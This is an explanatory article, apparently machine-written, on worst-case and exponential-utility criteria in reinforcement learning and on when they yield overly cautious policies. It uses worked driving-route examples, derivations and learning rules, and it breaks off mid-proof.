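# Worst-case and risk-sensitive criteria in reinforcement learning, and why they can produce overly restrictive policies

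## Why not simply maximise the average return?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. The usual aim is to earn the most reward on average. Worst-case and risk-sensitive criteria instead give extra weight to bad outcomes. They are attractive for tasks such as helicopter control or investment, where a rare failure can outweigh many small gains. Critics have argued since the late 1990s that these criteria make the agent so cautious that it gives up too much reward.

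Three such criteria recur in the literature. The worst-case criterion, which Matthias Heger brought into reinforcement learning in 1994, selects the course of action whose worst possible result is best. The exponential-utility criterion, which Ronald Howard and James Matheson proposed in 1972, averages the results after an exponential function has magnified the bad ones. The third, which Peter Geibel and Fritz Wysotzki used in 2005, is the probability that the system ever enters an error state, such as an overflowing tank.

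### The basic machinery

The mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend on the present state and action alone, whatever happened earlier. A policy π is a rule that assigns an action to every state. One run of a policy yields a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the return is their discounted sum:

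R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Because chance decides which states follow, two runs of the same policy can give different returns. The value of the policy is the average over all such runs:

V(s) = E[R | start in state s and follow π]

The risk-neutral criterion selects the policy with the highest value. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) explains that it is called risk-neutral because it ignores the variance of the rewards and everything else about their distribution except the mean.

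To find that policy, write Q(s, a) for the average return from taking action a in state s and acting in the best way afterwards. These numbers satisfy the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. Anyone who knows P and r can solve the equation by computation and then take, in each state, the action with the largest Q. This is model-based planning. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, dispenses with the model. After each observed step from s to s′ with reward r, the agent corrects its current estimate a little:

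Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here α is a small step size. The agent doesn't need to know P, because next states occur with the frequencies given by P, and many small corrections average out to the sum in the Bellman equation. This works because the average is the outermost operation in that equation, so a single observed step gives an unbiased estimate of the whole right-hand side. The exponential-utility criterion takes the logarithm of the average, so an estimate from a single step is no longer unbiased.

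### Ten minutes, or a hundred

Suppose a driver has two routes to the same place. The short one takes 10 minutes, except that with probability 0.001 it takes 100. The long one always takes 20. Let the reward be minus the travel time, without discounting. The short route takes 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 100 = 10.09 minutes on average, so it has the higher average return and is the risk-neutral choice.

The possibility of a 100-minute trip adds 0.09 minutes to the average and has no other effect on the choice. A third road that always took 10.09 minutes would rank equal to the short route, although nobody on it would ever be late. The long route would have the lower average only if the bad trip lasted more than 10,010 minutes, nearly a week, with its probability still one in a thousand, or if that probability rose above one in nine with the bad trip still lasting 100 minutes.

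For a commuter this is the right answer. Over a thousand independent trips, the short route takes about 10,090 minutes and the long one 20,000. The commuter has a 63 per cent chance of at least one 100-minute trip, but will almost certainly still save time overall. The short route loses only if 112 or more of the thousand trips go wrong, and the expected number is one. Indifference to risk is harmless here because the commuter makes many trips and can set out again the morning after a bad one.

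A good average over many trips does not help an ambulance patient who needs treatment within half an hour, because that patient makes only one trip and later trips cannot make up for the loss. García and Fernández give the example of a robot helicopter that is learning to fly and cannot recover on its own after a crash. Much of the theory assumes that a process is ergodic, meaning that some policy leads from any state back to any other, but many dangerous tasks do not meet this condition. A crash ends the series of flights needed to benefit from a good average. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, had this kind of problem in mind when he warned that the expected value "can be treacherous" as a decision criterion.

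Discounting can make matters worse. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one good state and one bad one. In the good state, a safe action earns 0 and keeps the agent there, while a risky action earns 1 but has a 1 per cent chance of moving it permanently to the bad state, where every step earns −10. An agent that keeps taking the risky action is certain to reach the bad state eventually, after a hundred steps on average. But with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a loss a hundred steps away barely affects the return. Always taking the risky action gives an average return of about 0.917, compared with 0 for always taking the safe one, so a risk-neutral agent takes the risky action. Under an exponential criterion with moderate risk aversion, the risky policy scores −47.59, far worse than the safe one.

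The fault may lie in the rewards rather than in averaging them. If a late ambulance means a death, a penalty of 100 is too small, and any penalty above 10,010 would make the risk-neutral driver take the long way round. Changing the rewards has theoretical support, since von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that anyone with consistent preferences among gambles behaves as if maximising the average of some utility. In practice, however, Neuneier and Mihatsch (1998), in *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, object that punishing large losses more heavily requires a good deal of prior knowledge and makes the decision process more complex. If the harm depends on a total, such as whether the whole trip exceeds the 30 minutes a patient can survive, the agent also has to keep a running total as part of its state, which multiplies the number of states. A separate criterion for risk lets the designer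 leave the rewards as they are.

### What the driver does not know

One answer from control engineering was to design against the worst disturbance. The engineer assumes that wind, load or sensor error takes the most damaging value within a stated range, then picks the controller that performs best under those conditions. The other answer was to pass the costs through an exponential function before averaging them, so that doubling a cost much more than doubles its effect on the average. *Risk-Sensitive Control*, a set of online course notes, credits the exponential approach to Howard and Matheson and to Jacobson (1973).

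The meaning of "worst" depends on the source of uncertainty. García and Fernández distinguish inherent uncertainty, the randomness of the system, from parameter uncertainty, ignorance of the system's true probabilities or rewards. Researchers still use this distinction. For example, *R2L* (2025), a paper on reliable reinforcement learning, traces risk either to randomness in the process or to incomplete knowledge of the world.

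A driver who knows that the chance of a 100-minute trip is 0.001 still cannot tell whether today's trip will be one. This uncertainty is inherent, and more driving does not remove it. A newcomer who has made twenty quick trips on the short route is also unsure of the chance itself. At the usual 95 per cent level, twenty quick trips are compatible with a chance of delay as high as 14 per cent, and above 11 per cent the long route is better even on average. More driving reduces this second kind of uncertainty, and six more quick trips would bring the upper limit below 11 per cent.

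Each kind of uncertainty has its own worst-case criterion. Against inherent uncertainty, the decision maker looks at the worst return that a policy can produce. Against parameter uncertainty, the decision maker draws up an uncertainty set 𝒫, a collection of models any of which might be true, and solves

maximise over π the minimum over P in 𝒫 of E[R | π, P]

which is how Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, define the robust Markov decision process. The formula still contains an average. Only the model is hostile; the luck within it is ordinary luck.

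The difference can change which route the driver chooses. Suppose the uncertainty set contains every probability of delay from 0 to 1 per cent. Under the worst model in the set, the short route takes 10.9 minutes on average, so the robust driver still takes it. A driver who guards against the worst single trip compares 100 minutes on the short route with 20 on the long one, and takes the long route. Critics of "worst-case" methods often do not specify which of these two criteria they mean, and evidence about one does not apply to the other.

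García and Fernández build this distinction into a classification that much later work has taken over. They first separate methods that change the criterion from methods that keep it and change how the agent explores while it learns. The criteria then fall into four groups:

- worst-case criteria, under inherent or parameter uncertainty;
- risk-sensitive criteria, which combine return and risk in one score and have a coefficient that sets the balance;
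- constrained criteria, which maximise the average return among the policies that respect some limit;
- others, mostly from finance, such as value at risk.

The paper places exponential utility in the risk-sensitive group. It puts the work of Geibel and Wysotzki there too, because one can subtract a multiple of the error probability from the average return. Their work would fit equally well in the constrained group, since one can also cap the error probability and maximise the return under that cap. Constrained criteria can lead to excessive caution, as worst-case criteria can. The paper lists the choice of the limit as one of their main drawbacks, because a badly chosen limit makes the method too permissive or too restrictive.

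### The charge

In 2002 Mihatsch and Neuneier, then at Siemens, argued for their own learning method by criticising the two tools that control theory offered. They called the worst-case criterion "typically too restrictive", a complaint that later authors cite, and they saw no "obvious way to design" a model-free learning algorithm for exponential utility.

Neuneier and Mihatsch had given their reasons four years earlier. They argued that the worst-case criterion takes full account of very rare events that never happen in practice, and that the resulting policies usually perform worse on average than the application requires. They gave the example of an investor who chooses at each step between cash and a stock. Since the price can always fall, the worst-case investor never buys. They confirmed this on an artificial stock market, where the worst-case solution held cash in every state. This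 is good evidence that the criterion can stop an agent from taking any risk, but weak evidence for "typically", which is a claim about applications in general. An investor who can always hold cash without loss is close to the least favourable case for the criterion. García and Fernández also call the criterion "too restrictive" in 2015, but they cite the 2002 paper for this, so their agreement should not count as a second finding. They do also report an unfavourable experiment by Gaskett.

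The criticism of exponential utility is about learning, not the quality of the resulting policies. Neuneier and Mihatsch wrote in 1998 that a model-free algorithm was not possible, but in the 2002 version they said only that there was no obvious one. In May 2002 Borkar published *Q-learning for risk-sensitive control*, which gives a counterpart of Q-learning for finite Markov chains and proves that it converges. His setting was the long-run average cost, however, and discounted problems stayed open for much longer. Thoppe and colleagues claim the first Q-learning-style algorithms for exponential utility in discounted problems, but they apply the exponential at each step rather than to the whole discounted return.

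To test whether a policy is too restrictive one needs a measure. The cost of caution is the average return that a cautious policy gives up:

cost of caution = V(risk-neutral policy) − V(cautious policy)

The long route takes the driver an average of 20 − 10.09 = 9.91 minutes longer per trip. A policy is overly restrictive, often called "conservative", when the average return it gives up is out of proportion to the probability and harm of what it guards against. The long route averts a 100-minute trip once in a thousand journeys, so the driver spends an average of 9,910 extra minutes, or about 165 hours, for each one averted. That is far too restrictive if a 100-minute trip means a cold dinner, but most people would readily accept 165 hours of extra driving to prevent a death.

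The measure needs a figure for harm from outside the reward, and people will disagree about that figure. It also leans towards the risk-neutral side, because dividing the average return given up by the probability is itself a way of averaging. Someone who faces an unrepeatable choice may reasonably give up more return than the measure recommends. It does still separate the easy cases. In the two-state example of Thoppe and colleagues, the safe policy gives up an average return of 0.917 to avoid a permanent loss that the gambler is certain to suffer eventually. Nobody would call that policy overly restrictive, although it refuses every gamble, just as the worst-case investor does.

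## How does the worst-case criterion choose a policy, and how is it learned?

The worst-case criterion compares policies by the lowest return that each could produce. If Ω(π) stands for the set of runs that can happen under policy π, the agent has to solve

maximise over π the minimum over runs w in Ω(π) of R(w)

García and Fernández put an expected value inside this minimum, but the expectation changes nothing because a fixed run has a fixed return. Heger's agent minimises the largest discounted total cost that a policy can incur. Reversing the sign of the costs gives the formula above.

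When a task has no end, the worst return that "can happen" may itself have probability zero. A commuter who drives the short route every day forever has probability zero of being delayed on every trip. But a delay on each of the first hundred trips has a tiny positive probability, and discounting makes later trips count for very little. Returns arbitrarily close to the worst therefore have positive probability.

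### From the worst run to the worst step

A long task has too many possible runs to list, but the criterion is still usable because the return is recursive. It equals the first reward plus γ times the return from the next state onwards. Let V(s) be the best worst-case return that the agent can secure from state s. If it takes action a and lands in s′, the best worst-case return it can secure is r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′). The reward now depends on s′ as well, because a delayed trip earns less than a quick one.

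Adding a reward and multiplying by a positive γ leave returns in the same order. So the worst run from s starts with the successor that makes this sum smallest, and continues with the worst run from there. The agent then picks the action whose smallest sum is largest:

V(s) = max over a of min over s′ with P(s′ | s, a) > 0 of [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

The worst-case Bellman equation takes a minimum over successors where the ordinary one takes a sum weighted by P. The minimum includes every successor with nonzero probability under P, regardless of how large that probability is, so a successor with probability one in a billion counts as much as one with probability one half.

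In the two-state example of Thoppe and colleagues, a risky action earns 1 per step but may send the agent permanently to a state that earns −10 per step. With γ = 0.9, the bad state has a value of −10/(1 − 0.9) = −100, so the risky action can lead to a return of 1 + 0.9 × (−100) = −89. The safe action gives 0, so the worst-case agent takes it. If the chance of entering the bad state drops from 1 per cent to one in a billion, the average return of the risky policy rises from 0.917 to almost 10, the maximum possible in this task. The worst-case agent still compares −89 with 0 and chooses the safe action.

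The agent also assumes the worst luck at every step. Over a thousand trips, without discounting, the worst-case total on the short route is 100,000 minutes. This happens only if every trip is delayed, which has a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰.

The worst-case equation doesn't use probabilities, so a designer can apply it knowing what might happen but not how often. The difficulty is deciding which successors to include as possible. Almost anything could delay a car, and a designer who allows only for a jam on the short route may get the opposite recommendation from one who also allows for a closed bridge on the long route.

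Returns above the minimum don't affect the choice of policy either. A route that took 10 minutes on most days and 20 on a few would tie with the route that always takes 20, even though it is never slower. A sensible designer would break such ties by average return.

### One unit of average against a loss of 266

Heger illustrated the criterion with a task of three states and two policies, π and μ, which García and Fernández reproduce:

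| Policy | Average return | Worst return |
|---|---|---|
| π | 311 + 2γ | 44 + 2γ |
| μ | 310 + 2γ | 310 + 2γ |

All four figures contain 2γ, so the discount factor does not affect the choice. A risk-neutral agent picks π for the one extra unit of average return. A worst-case agent picks μ, giving up that unit to rule out a return 266 units lower. Since the average return of μ equals its minimum, μ must give the same return on every run, just as the long route always takes 20 minutes.

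Few people would call μ overly restrictive on these figures. But how worthwhile the trade is depends on how often π yields the bad return. If it does so once in ten runs, the agent gives up ten units of return for each bad run it avoids. If it does so once in ten thousand runs, the agent gives up 10,000 units, far more than the 266 at stake. The worst-case agent picks μ either way, and would still pick it if π averaged 3,000. Heger's example favors his criterion about as much as Neuneier and Mihatsch's example of an investor who can always hold cash favors their criticism of it. We can't conclude much about ordinary tasks from either example.

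### Learning the minimum from experience

Solving the equation by computation requires the list of possible successors. Q̂-learning (pronounced "Q-hat"), Heger's counterpart to Q-learning, lets the agent do without the list. It stores a number Q̂(s, a) for each state and action, an estimate of the worst return from taking a in s and acting in the best way afterwards. After each observed step from s to s′ with reward r, the agent looks up the highest estimate in s′, multiplies it by γ and adds r. If the result is lower than the stored number, it replaces that number. Otherwise the agent changes nothing:

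Q̂(s, a) ← min[ Q̂(s, a), r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) ]

The worst-case update has no step size because it tracks a minimum, which does not depend on how often each outcome occurs. Once the agent has seen the worst outcome, seeing it again adds no information. Ordinary Q-learning estimates an average, so it needs step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. In *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model*, Littman and Szepesvári (1996) require that, for each state and action, the step sizes add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number.

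The drawback is that an estimate can never rise, so one that starts below the true worst-case value stays below it. Every estimate must therefore start at or above that value. A safe starting point is the largest possible reward divided by 1 − γ, which is the return from earning that reward at every step.

The route example is small enough to work by hand. The task ends on arrival, so the future term is 0. No trip earns more than 0, so both estimates can start at 0. The driver always takes the route with the higher estimate.

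| Trip | Route and time | r + γ max Q̂ | Q̂(short) | Q̂(long) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | short, 10 minutes | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| 2 | long, 20 minutes | −20 | −10 | −20 |
| 3 | short, 10 minutes | −10 | −10 | −20 |
| 4 | short, 100 minutes | −100 | −100 | −20 |

On the second trip the driver tries the long route because its untested value of 0 is higher than −10. The third trip changes no values, and more quick trips wouldn't either. The table puts the delay on trip 4 to keep the example short, since a delay with a probability of 0.001 would take a thousand short trips on average to occur. After the delay the driver always takes the long route. Another quick trip on the short route would not raise its value, because the lower of −100 and −10 is −100.

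After the same delay, a Q-learning driver with a step size of 0.1 would lower an estimate of −10 for the short route to −19, which is still better than −20. The driver would stay on the short route, and later quick trips would bring the estimate back towards −10. If the Q̂-learning driver had started with estimates of −200 for both routes, no trip could have changed either one.

Until it experiences a delay, the worst-case learner prefers the short route, as a risk-neutral learner does. Q̂-learning protects the agent only from outcomes it has already experienced, so it is little use to a robot helicopter that cannot recover from a crash. The final Q̂ values are essentially a lower bound on value, as García and Fernández describe them, but during learning the estimates lie above the worst-case value and make actions look safer than they are.

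In tasks with several steps, value estimates that are too high also fall slowly. For the bad state that earns −10 per step, with γ = 0.9 and a starting estimate of 10, the first update gives −10 + 0.9 × 10 = −1, the second gives −10.9 and the third −19.81. Each update removes a tenth of the remaining distance to the true value of −100, because it uses an estimate of future reward that is still too high.

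### Why the estimates converge

Q̂-learning reaches the correct values if there are finitely many states and actions, γ is below 1, each transition has a fixed reward, the starting estimates are optimistic, and the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

First, no estimate ever falls below the true value. Suppose every estimate is at or above its true value before an update. Then r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) is at least as large as the same expression computed with the true values. That expression is at least as large as its minimum over all successors, which is the true value of the action. So the updated estimate is still at or above the true value.

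Estimates that never rise and cannot fall below a floor must settle somewhere. Because the agent keeps trying every action, every possible successor keeps turning up, and each one pushes the estimate down to r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) or lower. The settled numbers therefore satisfy

Q̂(s, a) ≤ min over s′ of [ r(s, a, s′) + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) ]

Repeatedly substituting the inequality into its own right-hand side replaces the estimates with actual rewards further and further into the future, while γ shrinks the contribution of the remaining estimates towards zero. In the limit, the settled estimates are no higher than the true values. They are also no lower, so the two are equal.

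An agent needs less exploration if it only has to find a good policy, rather than learn the correct value of every action. It can always take the action with the highest estimate. Untried actions start with inflated estimates, so the agent tries them until poor results lower those estimates. If it keeps taking one action in a state forever, every possible successor has had a chance to lower that action's estimate, and the estimate is still the highest in that state. Since no other action's estimate is below its true value, no other action can be better in the worst case. Optimistic starting values therefore replace random exploration, at least in the states that the agent keeps visiting. The resulting policy may still do poorly on average. García and Fernández report that Gaskett's unfavourable test used this kind of greedy choice.

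### Leaving out the rarest outcomes

Heger himself proposed a milder criterion in 1994. Choose a small probability α (unrelated to the step size in Q-learning) and disregard the worst returns as long as their combined probability stays below α. The lowest return that remains is the α-value of the policy:

α-value of π = the largest m for which the probability of R < m is below α

Apart from ties and gaps, the α-value is a quantile. As α shrinks to zero, the α-value becomes the worst return. With α at 1 per cent, the driver disregards the 100-minute trip on the short route because its probability is only 0.1 per cent. The short route's α-value is then −10, against −20 for the long route, so the driver takes the short route. With α at 0.05 per cent, the delay counts in full and the driver takes the long route.

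This is less pessimistic than pure worst-case control, as García and Fernández note. But α is a sharp threshold. The driver's choice flips when the probability of delay crosses α, and a delay less likely than α is ignored whether it lasts 100 minutes or a week. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does account for the size of rare losses, because it averages the outcomes within the worst fraction of cases.

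The α-value also lacks the recursion that makes the worst case easy to compute. Suppose the driver applies the 1 per cent rule separately to each of a thousand short trips. The calculation then leaves out every delay and gives a total of 10,000 minutes, although at least one delay is more likely than not. Applying the rule to the total gives a different answer, because the small probabilities left out on each trip add up. Five or more delays have a probability of about 0.4 per cent and four or more about 1.9 per cent, so the driver must allow for four, and the α-value is −10,360. An agent that wants the α-value of the whole return therefore has to track how much of its allowance for ignored outcomes it has used, and cannot simply replace one operation in the Q̂-learning update.

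### When the values are only approximate

So far the agent has stored a separate number for every state and action. Most practical tasks have too many states for this, so programs use a neural network or another approximation, and the convergence proof no longer applies. For average costs, *Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023), a chapter of online notes, gives a standard bound on how much a policy loses by relying on inaccurate values. If the values are wrong by at most ε in every state, the policy that looks best according to them loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ) compared with the optimal one. This is 18ε when γ = 0.9 and 198ε when γ = 0.99. According to the notes, the bound is probably loose.

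Heger (1996), in *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks*, extended this kind of analysis to the worst-case criterion. It is easy to see why an extension is possible. An error of ε in the values misleads the agent by at most γε when it looks one step ahead. After that step the agent follows its own policy, whose value differs from the estimate by at most ε plus the loss. Hence

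loss ≤ γε + γ(ε + loss)

and solving for the loss gives the bound above. The argument needs only one property of the average, namely that changing every number on a list by at most ε changes the average by at most ε. The minimum has the same property. In the worst-case version, however, "loss" means a loss of worst-case return, so the bound puts no limit on the cost of caution, which is a loss of average return.

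Approximation can also make the agent more pessimistic than the criterion itself. State aggregation, a common technique, treats a group of similar states as one. According to García and Fernández, Jiang and colleagues combined it with Q̂-learning in 1998 and gave a convergence theory, and Chakravorty and Hyland (2003) derived error bounds for a related method. With a running minimum, the worst experience in any state sets the estimate for the whole group. If the driver treats summer and winter as one state, a single icy morning in January determines the route in July. Under Q-learning, the same morning would shift the shared estimate only slightly.

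### An opponent who picks the successor

Averages and minima turn up side by side in the general model of Littman and Szepesvári. They observed that the Bellman equation performs two separate operations: one summarises the values of the possible next states, and the other summarises the values of the available actions. Changing either operation gives a different decision problem:

| Problem | Over next states | Over actions |
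|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Markov decision process | average | maximum |
| Evaluation of a fixed policy | average | average weighted by the policy |
| Worst-case criterion | minimum over possible states | maximum |
| Game in which two players take turns | average | maximum or minimum, depending on whose turn it is |

Littman and Szepesvári call the worst-case model "risk-sensitive", a name that later authors usually keep for criteria with an adjustable degree of caution.

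The main requirement is that both operations be non-expansions. An operation is a non-expansion if changing each input by at most some amount changes the result by at most that amount, the same property used in the loss bound. The maximum, minimum, mean and median all qualify. The mode and the Boltzmann average, whose weights grow exponentially with the values, do not. If both operations qualify and γ is below 1, applying the right-hand side of the equation to any two sets of values multiplies the distance between them by at most γ. The equation then has exactly one solution, and anyone who knows the possible transitions and rewards can find it by starting from arbitrary values and repeating the calculation.

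Learning is harder to analyse, because the agent updates one state at a time and uses estimates that are still changing. Littman and Szepesvári proved that, under certain conditions, it is enough to show that the learning rule would give the right answer if the values of the next states were already correct and fixed. This reduces the problem to estimating an average from samples for Q-learning, and to finding the smallest number on a finite list for the worst case. *A Unified Analysis of Value-Function-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Szepesvári and Littman, 1999) includes risk-sensitive reinforcement learning among the applications of this theorem.

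The table also suggests reading the worst-case criterion as a game. The agent chooses an action, then an opponent who wants the lowest return chooses among the possible successors. Discounting once per pair of moves gives the minimax Bellman equation. Because the opponent sees the action before choosing, the agent gains nothing by acting at random, though it might in a game with simultaneous moves, such as rock-paper-scissors. Littman and Szepesvári note that in games with alternating moves, each player has an optimal policy that fixes one action per state.

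Planning for the worst case is reasonable in chess because the opponent is looking for the most damaging reply. Other drivers on the road are not, so a driver who plans as if they were gives up return to avoid moves they will hardly ever make.

The game also connects Heger's criterion with the robust Markov decision process, in which the opponent picks the probabilities from the uncertainty set and chance picks the successor. The robust driver who allowed for a delay probability of at most 1 per cent stayed on the short route. If that limit rises above one in nine, the driver switches to the long route. If the set allows every probability up to 100 per cent, the opponent makes the delay certain, and the driver compares 100 minutes with 20, as under Heger's criterion.

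## How does the exponential-utility criterion weigh risk?

Unlike the worst-case criterion, the exponential-utility criterion takes account of how likely each outcome is. It scores a policy by

−(1/θ) log E[exp(−θR)]

where R is the return and the risk coefficient θ, a number above zero, sets the strength of risk aversion. For a driver, whose return is minus the travel time T, the best route is the one with the smallest value of (1/θ) log E[exp(θT)], which is a number of minutes. At θ = 0.05 the short route, which takes 10 minutes or, with probability 0.001, 100, comes out at 11.7. The driver regards it as equal to a road that always takes 11.7 minutes. This sure amount is the certain equivalent of the gamble.

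### Why an exponential?

Howard and Matheson's 1972 paper, *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, rests on one assumption, called the delta property, that adding a fixed sum to every prize in a gamble adds the same sum to its certain equivalent. For example, if roadworks add five minutes to every trip on the short route, quick or delayed, the route's certain equivalent should also rise by five minutes, from 11.7 to 16.7.

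Only two kinds of utility function have it. A utility function u turns each outcome x into a number, and the certain equivalent c of a gamble X is the sure amount with the same average utility, so that u(c) = E[u(X)]. Under the delta property, adding d to every prize gives u(c + d) = E[u(X + d)]. The shifted function u(x + d) therefore gives every gamble the same certain equivalent as u(x) does. Two utility functions that agree on all gambles can differ only in scale and zero point, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do, so

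u(x + d) = a(d) u(x) + b(d)

and differentiating with respect to x gives u′(x + d) = a(d) u′(x). Moving a distance d along the axis multiplies the slope by the same factor from any starting point. Smooth functions with this property are exponentials, so u′(x) is proportional to exp(−θx). If θ is zero, the slope is constant and u is linear, which is the risk-neutral case. If θ is positive, u(x) is −exp(−θx), apart from scale and zero point, and solving u(c) = E[u(X)] for c gives the formula at the start of this section.

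Under the delta property, wealth has no effect on which risks a person accepts. Someone who refuses a €100 coin-flip bet when poor but accepts it when rich violates the property. Real people behave like this, so exponential utility is an idealisation. Sladky, in *Risk sensitive and mean variance optimality in Markov decision processes*, cites Kirkwood's result that a well-chosen exponential closely approximates most other utility functions. But that result concerns a given decision, and the right θ for bets of €100 may be quite wrong for bets of €100,000.

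### Between the average and the worst outcome

Expanding the logarithm in powers of θ shows what the criterion responds to:

certain equivalent = mean − (θ/2) × variance + (θ²/6) × third central moment − …

For small θ, only the first two terms matter, as Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023) note in their survey, *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*. As θ approaches zero, the variance term disappears too, and the criterion becomes the ordinary average. *Markov Decision Processes with a New Optimality Criterion* (Jaquette, 1973) shows that a very slightly risk-averse agent compares policies by their mean return, then breaks ties by the second moment, any remaining ties by the third, and so on. The agent can satisfy this criterion with a policy that always takes the same action in the same state.

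How small θ must be depends on the size of the possible loss. The variance of the short route is about 8.09, which gives these figures:

| θ | Mean plus θ/2 × variance (minutes) | Exact certain equivalent (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.13 | 10.15 |
| 0.05 | 10.29 | 11.7 |
| 0.1 | 10.49 | 32.1 |
| 1 | 14.14 | 93.1 |

The approximation is good at θ = 0.01 and useless at θ = 0.1. A delayed trip takes 90 minutes longer than a quick one, so its exponential weight is exp(90θ) times as large. That factor is about 2.5 at θ = 0.01, 90 at θ = 0.05 and 8,100 at θ = 0.1. The odds against a delay are a thousand to one, and the factor outweighs them once it is well above 1,000. Since the long route's score is 20 minutes at every θ, the driver switches to it somewhere between θ = 0.05 and θ = 0.1.

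For large θ the worst outcome takes over. If the worst return R_min has probability p, the average of exp(−θR) is at least p × exp(−θR_min), and taking logarithms gives

R_min ≤ certain equivalent ≤ R_min + (1/θ) log(1/p)

As θ grows, the gap between the two bounds closes and the criterion approaches Heger's worst-case criterion. At any finite θ, the probability of the delay still matters, but only through its logarithm. With θ = 1, making the delay a million times rarer lowers the certain equivalent of the short route by just 13.8 minutes, from 93.1 to 79.3.

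The upper bound also limits how much a large prize can raise a gamble's value. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) gives an example in which an agent on a grid commits to one of six targets with different payoffs and distances. One target pays 40 or nothing at even odds, and a more distant one pays 70 or nothing. With a discount factor of 0.8, their average discounted values are 16 and 17.92, but at θ = 0.5 both have a certain equivalent of 1.386. This is 2 log 2, the most that any gamble with an even chance of nothing can be worth at that θ, however large the prize. The risk-neutral agent chooses the 70-or-nothing target. At θ = 0.5 the agent prefers a target that pays 40 or 10, and at θ = 1.5 it prefers one that pays a sure 20.

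### A product in place of a sum

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and this makes the criterion easy to compute for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Let U_n(i) be the smallest value of E[exp(−θ × remaining reward)] that the agent can achieve from state i with n steps left, and let U_0 be 1. If r(i, j, a) is the reward for moving from i to j under action a, then

U_{n+1}(i) = min over a of Σ_j p(i, j | a) exp(−θ r(i, j, a)) U_n(j)

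The agent minimises U because it is large when returns are bad. Working backwards from the last step gives the best action for every state and number of remaining steps, and −(1/θ) log U_n(i) is the certain equivalent. Howard and Matheson used this procedure for processes of limited duration, including ones whose probabilities and rewards change over time.

The recursion needs no record of past rewards. Rewards the agent has already earned scale the U of every available action by the same factor, so they cannot change which action is best. Sladky points out that only linear and exponential utilities separate in this way. With any other utility, the agent has to include its running total in the state.

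A less welcome consequence is that repeating the trip does not reduce risk aversion. For independent trips the averages of the exponentials multiply, so the certain equivalent of a thousand trips is a thousand times that of one. At θ = 0.1, the certain equivalent is about 32,100 minutes for a thousand short trips and 20,000 for a thousand long ones, so the commuter takes the long route every day. The exponential weights runs with more than a hundred delays heavily enough to determine this choice, even though such runs are nearly impossible.

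### The long run

A task without an end or a discount factor has no finite total to compare. Howard and Matheson therefore looked at the certain equivalent gain, the certain equivalent earned per step over a very long run. For a fixed policy, put the numbers

M(i, j) = p(i, j) exp(−θ r(i, j))

into a matrix. One step of the recursion multiplies the list of U values by M, so n steps multiply it by Mⁿ. After many steps the largest eigenvalue λ dominates, and each further step simply multiplies every U by λ. U_n therefore grows or shrinks like λⁿ, and the gain is −(1/θ) log λ.

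An agent that receives a reward of 0 or 2 at each step, independently and with equal probability, averages 1 per step. At θ = 1, each of the matrix's two rows has the entries 0.5 and 0.5 × e⁻² ≈ 0.068, and the largest eigenvalue is their sum, 0.568. The gain is −log 0.568 ≈ 0.57, so the exponential-utility criterion values these random rewards the same as a steady 0.57 per step. The worst-case criterion would value them at 0.

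The eigenvalue also depends on how rewards cluster. Suppose each reward repeats the previous one with probability 0.9. In the long run, half of all rewards are still 2 and the average is still 1, but a run of zeros now lasts ten steps on average. The matrix has rows (0.9, 0.014) and (0.1, 0.122), its largest eigenvalue is 0.902, and the gain drops to 0.10. A risk-neutral agent values the two processes equally over the long run.

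Choosing among policies takes two alternating steps, which *[Paper Note] Risk-sensitive Markov decision processes*, an online summary of the 1972 paper, sets out. To evaluate the current policy, one solves

exp(−θ(g + v_i)) = Σ_j p(i, j) exp(−θ(r(i, j) + v_j))

for the gain g and a number v_i for each state, with one of the v's set to zero. The differences between these numbers measure how much better it is to start in one state than in another. To improve the policy, one selects in each state the action with the largest −(1/θ) log Σ_j p(i, j | a) exp(−θ(r(i, j, a) + v_j)). The procedure stops when no action changes.

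Howard and Matheson assumed that under every policy each state can eventually lead to every other and the process doesn't cycle with a fixed period. Without the first condition, the gain can depend on the starting state even where a risk-neutral agent's average would not. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz attribute this dependence to transient states, which the process eventually leaves for good. A risk-neutral agent can ignore them over a long run, but exponential utility may give great weight to the small chance of staying in one for a very long time.

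### A game in which nature pays

The exponential score has another interpretation, in which the agent takes an ordinary average but someone has tampered with the probabilities. Imagine an opponent, whom game theorists call nature, who may replace the true probabilities p with others, q. Nature wants the return to be low but has to pay the agent for the change. The size of the change is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

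KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log[ q(x)/p(x) ]

which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. It is infinite if q allows an outcome that p rules out. When each unit of divergence costs nature 1/θ,

−(1/θ) log E_p[exp(−θR)] = min over q of { E_q[R] + (1/θ) KL(q‖p) }

To prove this, let q* be the distribution obtained by multiplying each p(x) by exp(−θR(x)) and rescaling so that the total is 1. Writing out log(q/q*), averaging it under q and dividing by θ gives

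E_q[R] + (1/θ) KL(q‖p) = certain equivalent + (1/θ) KL(q‖q*)

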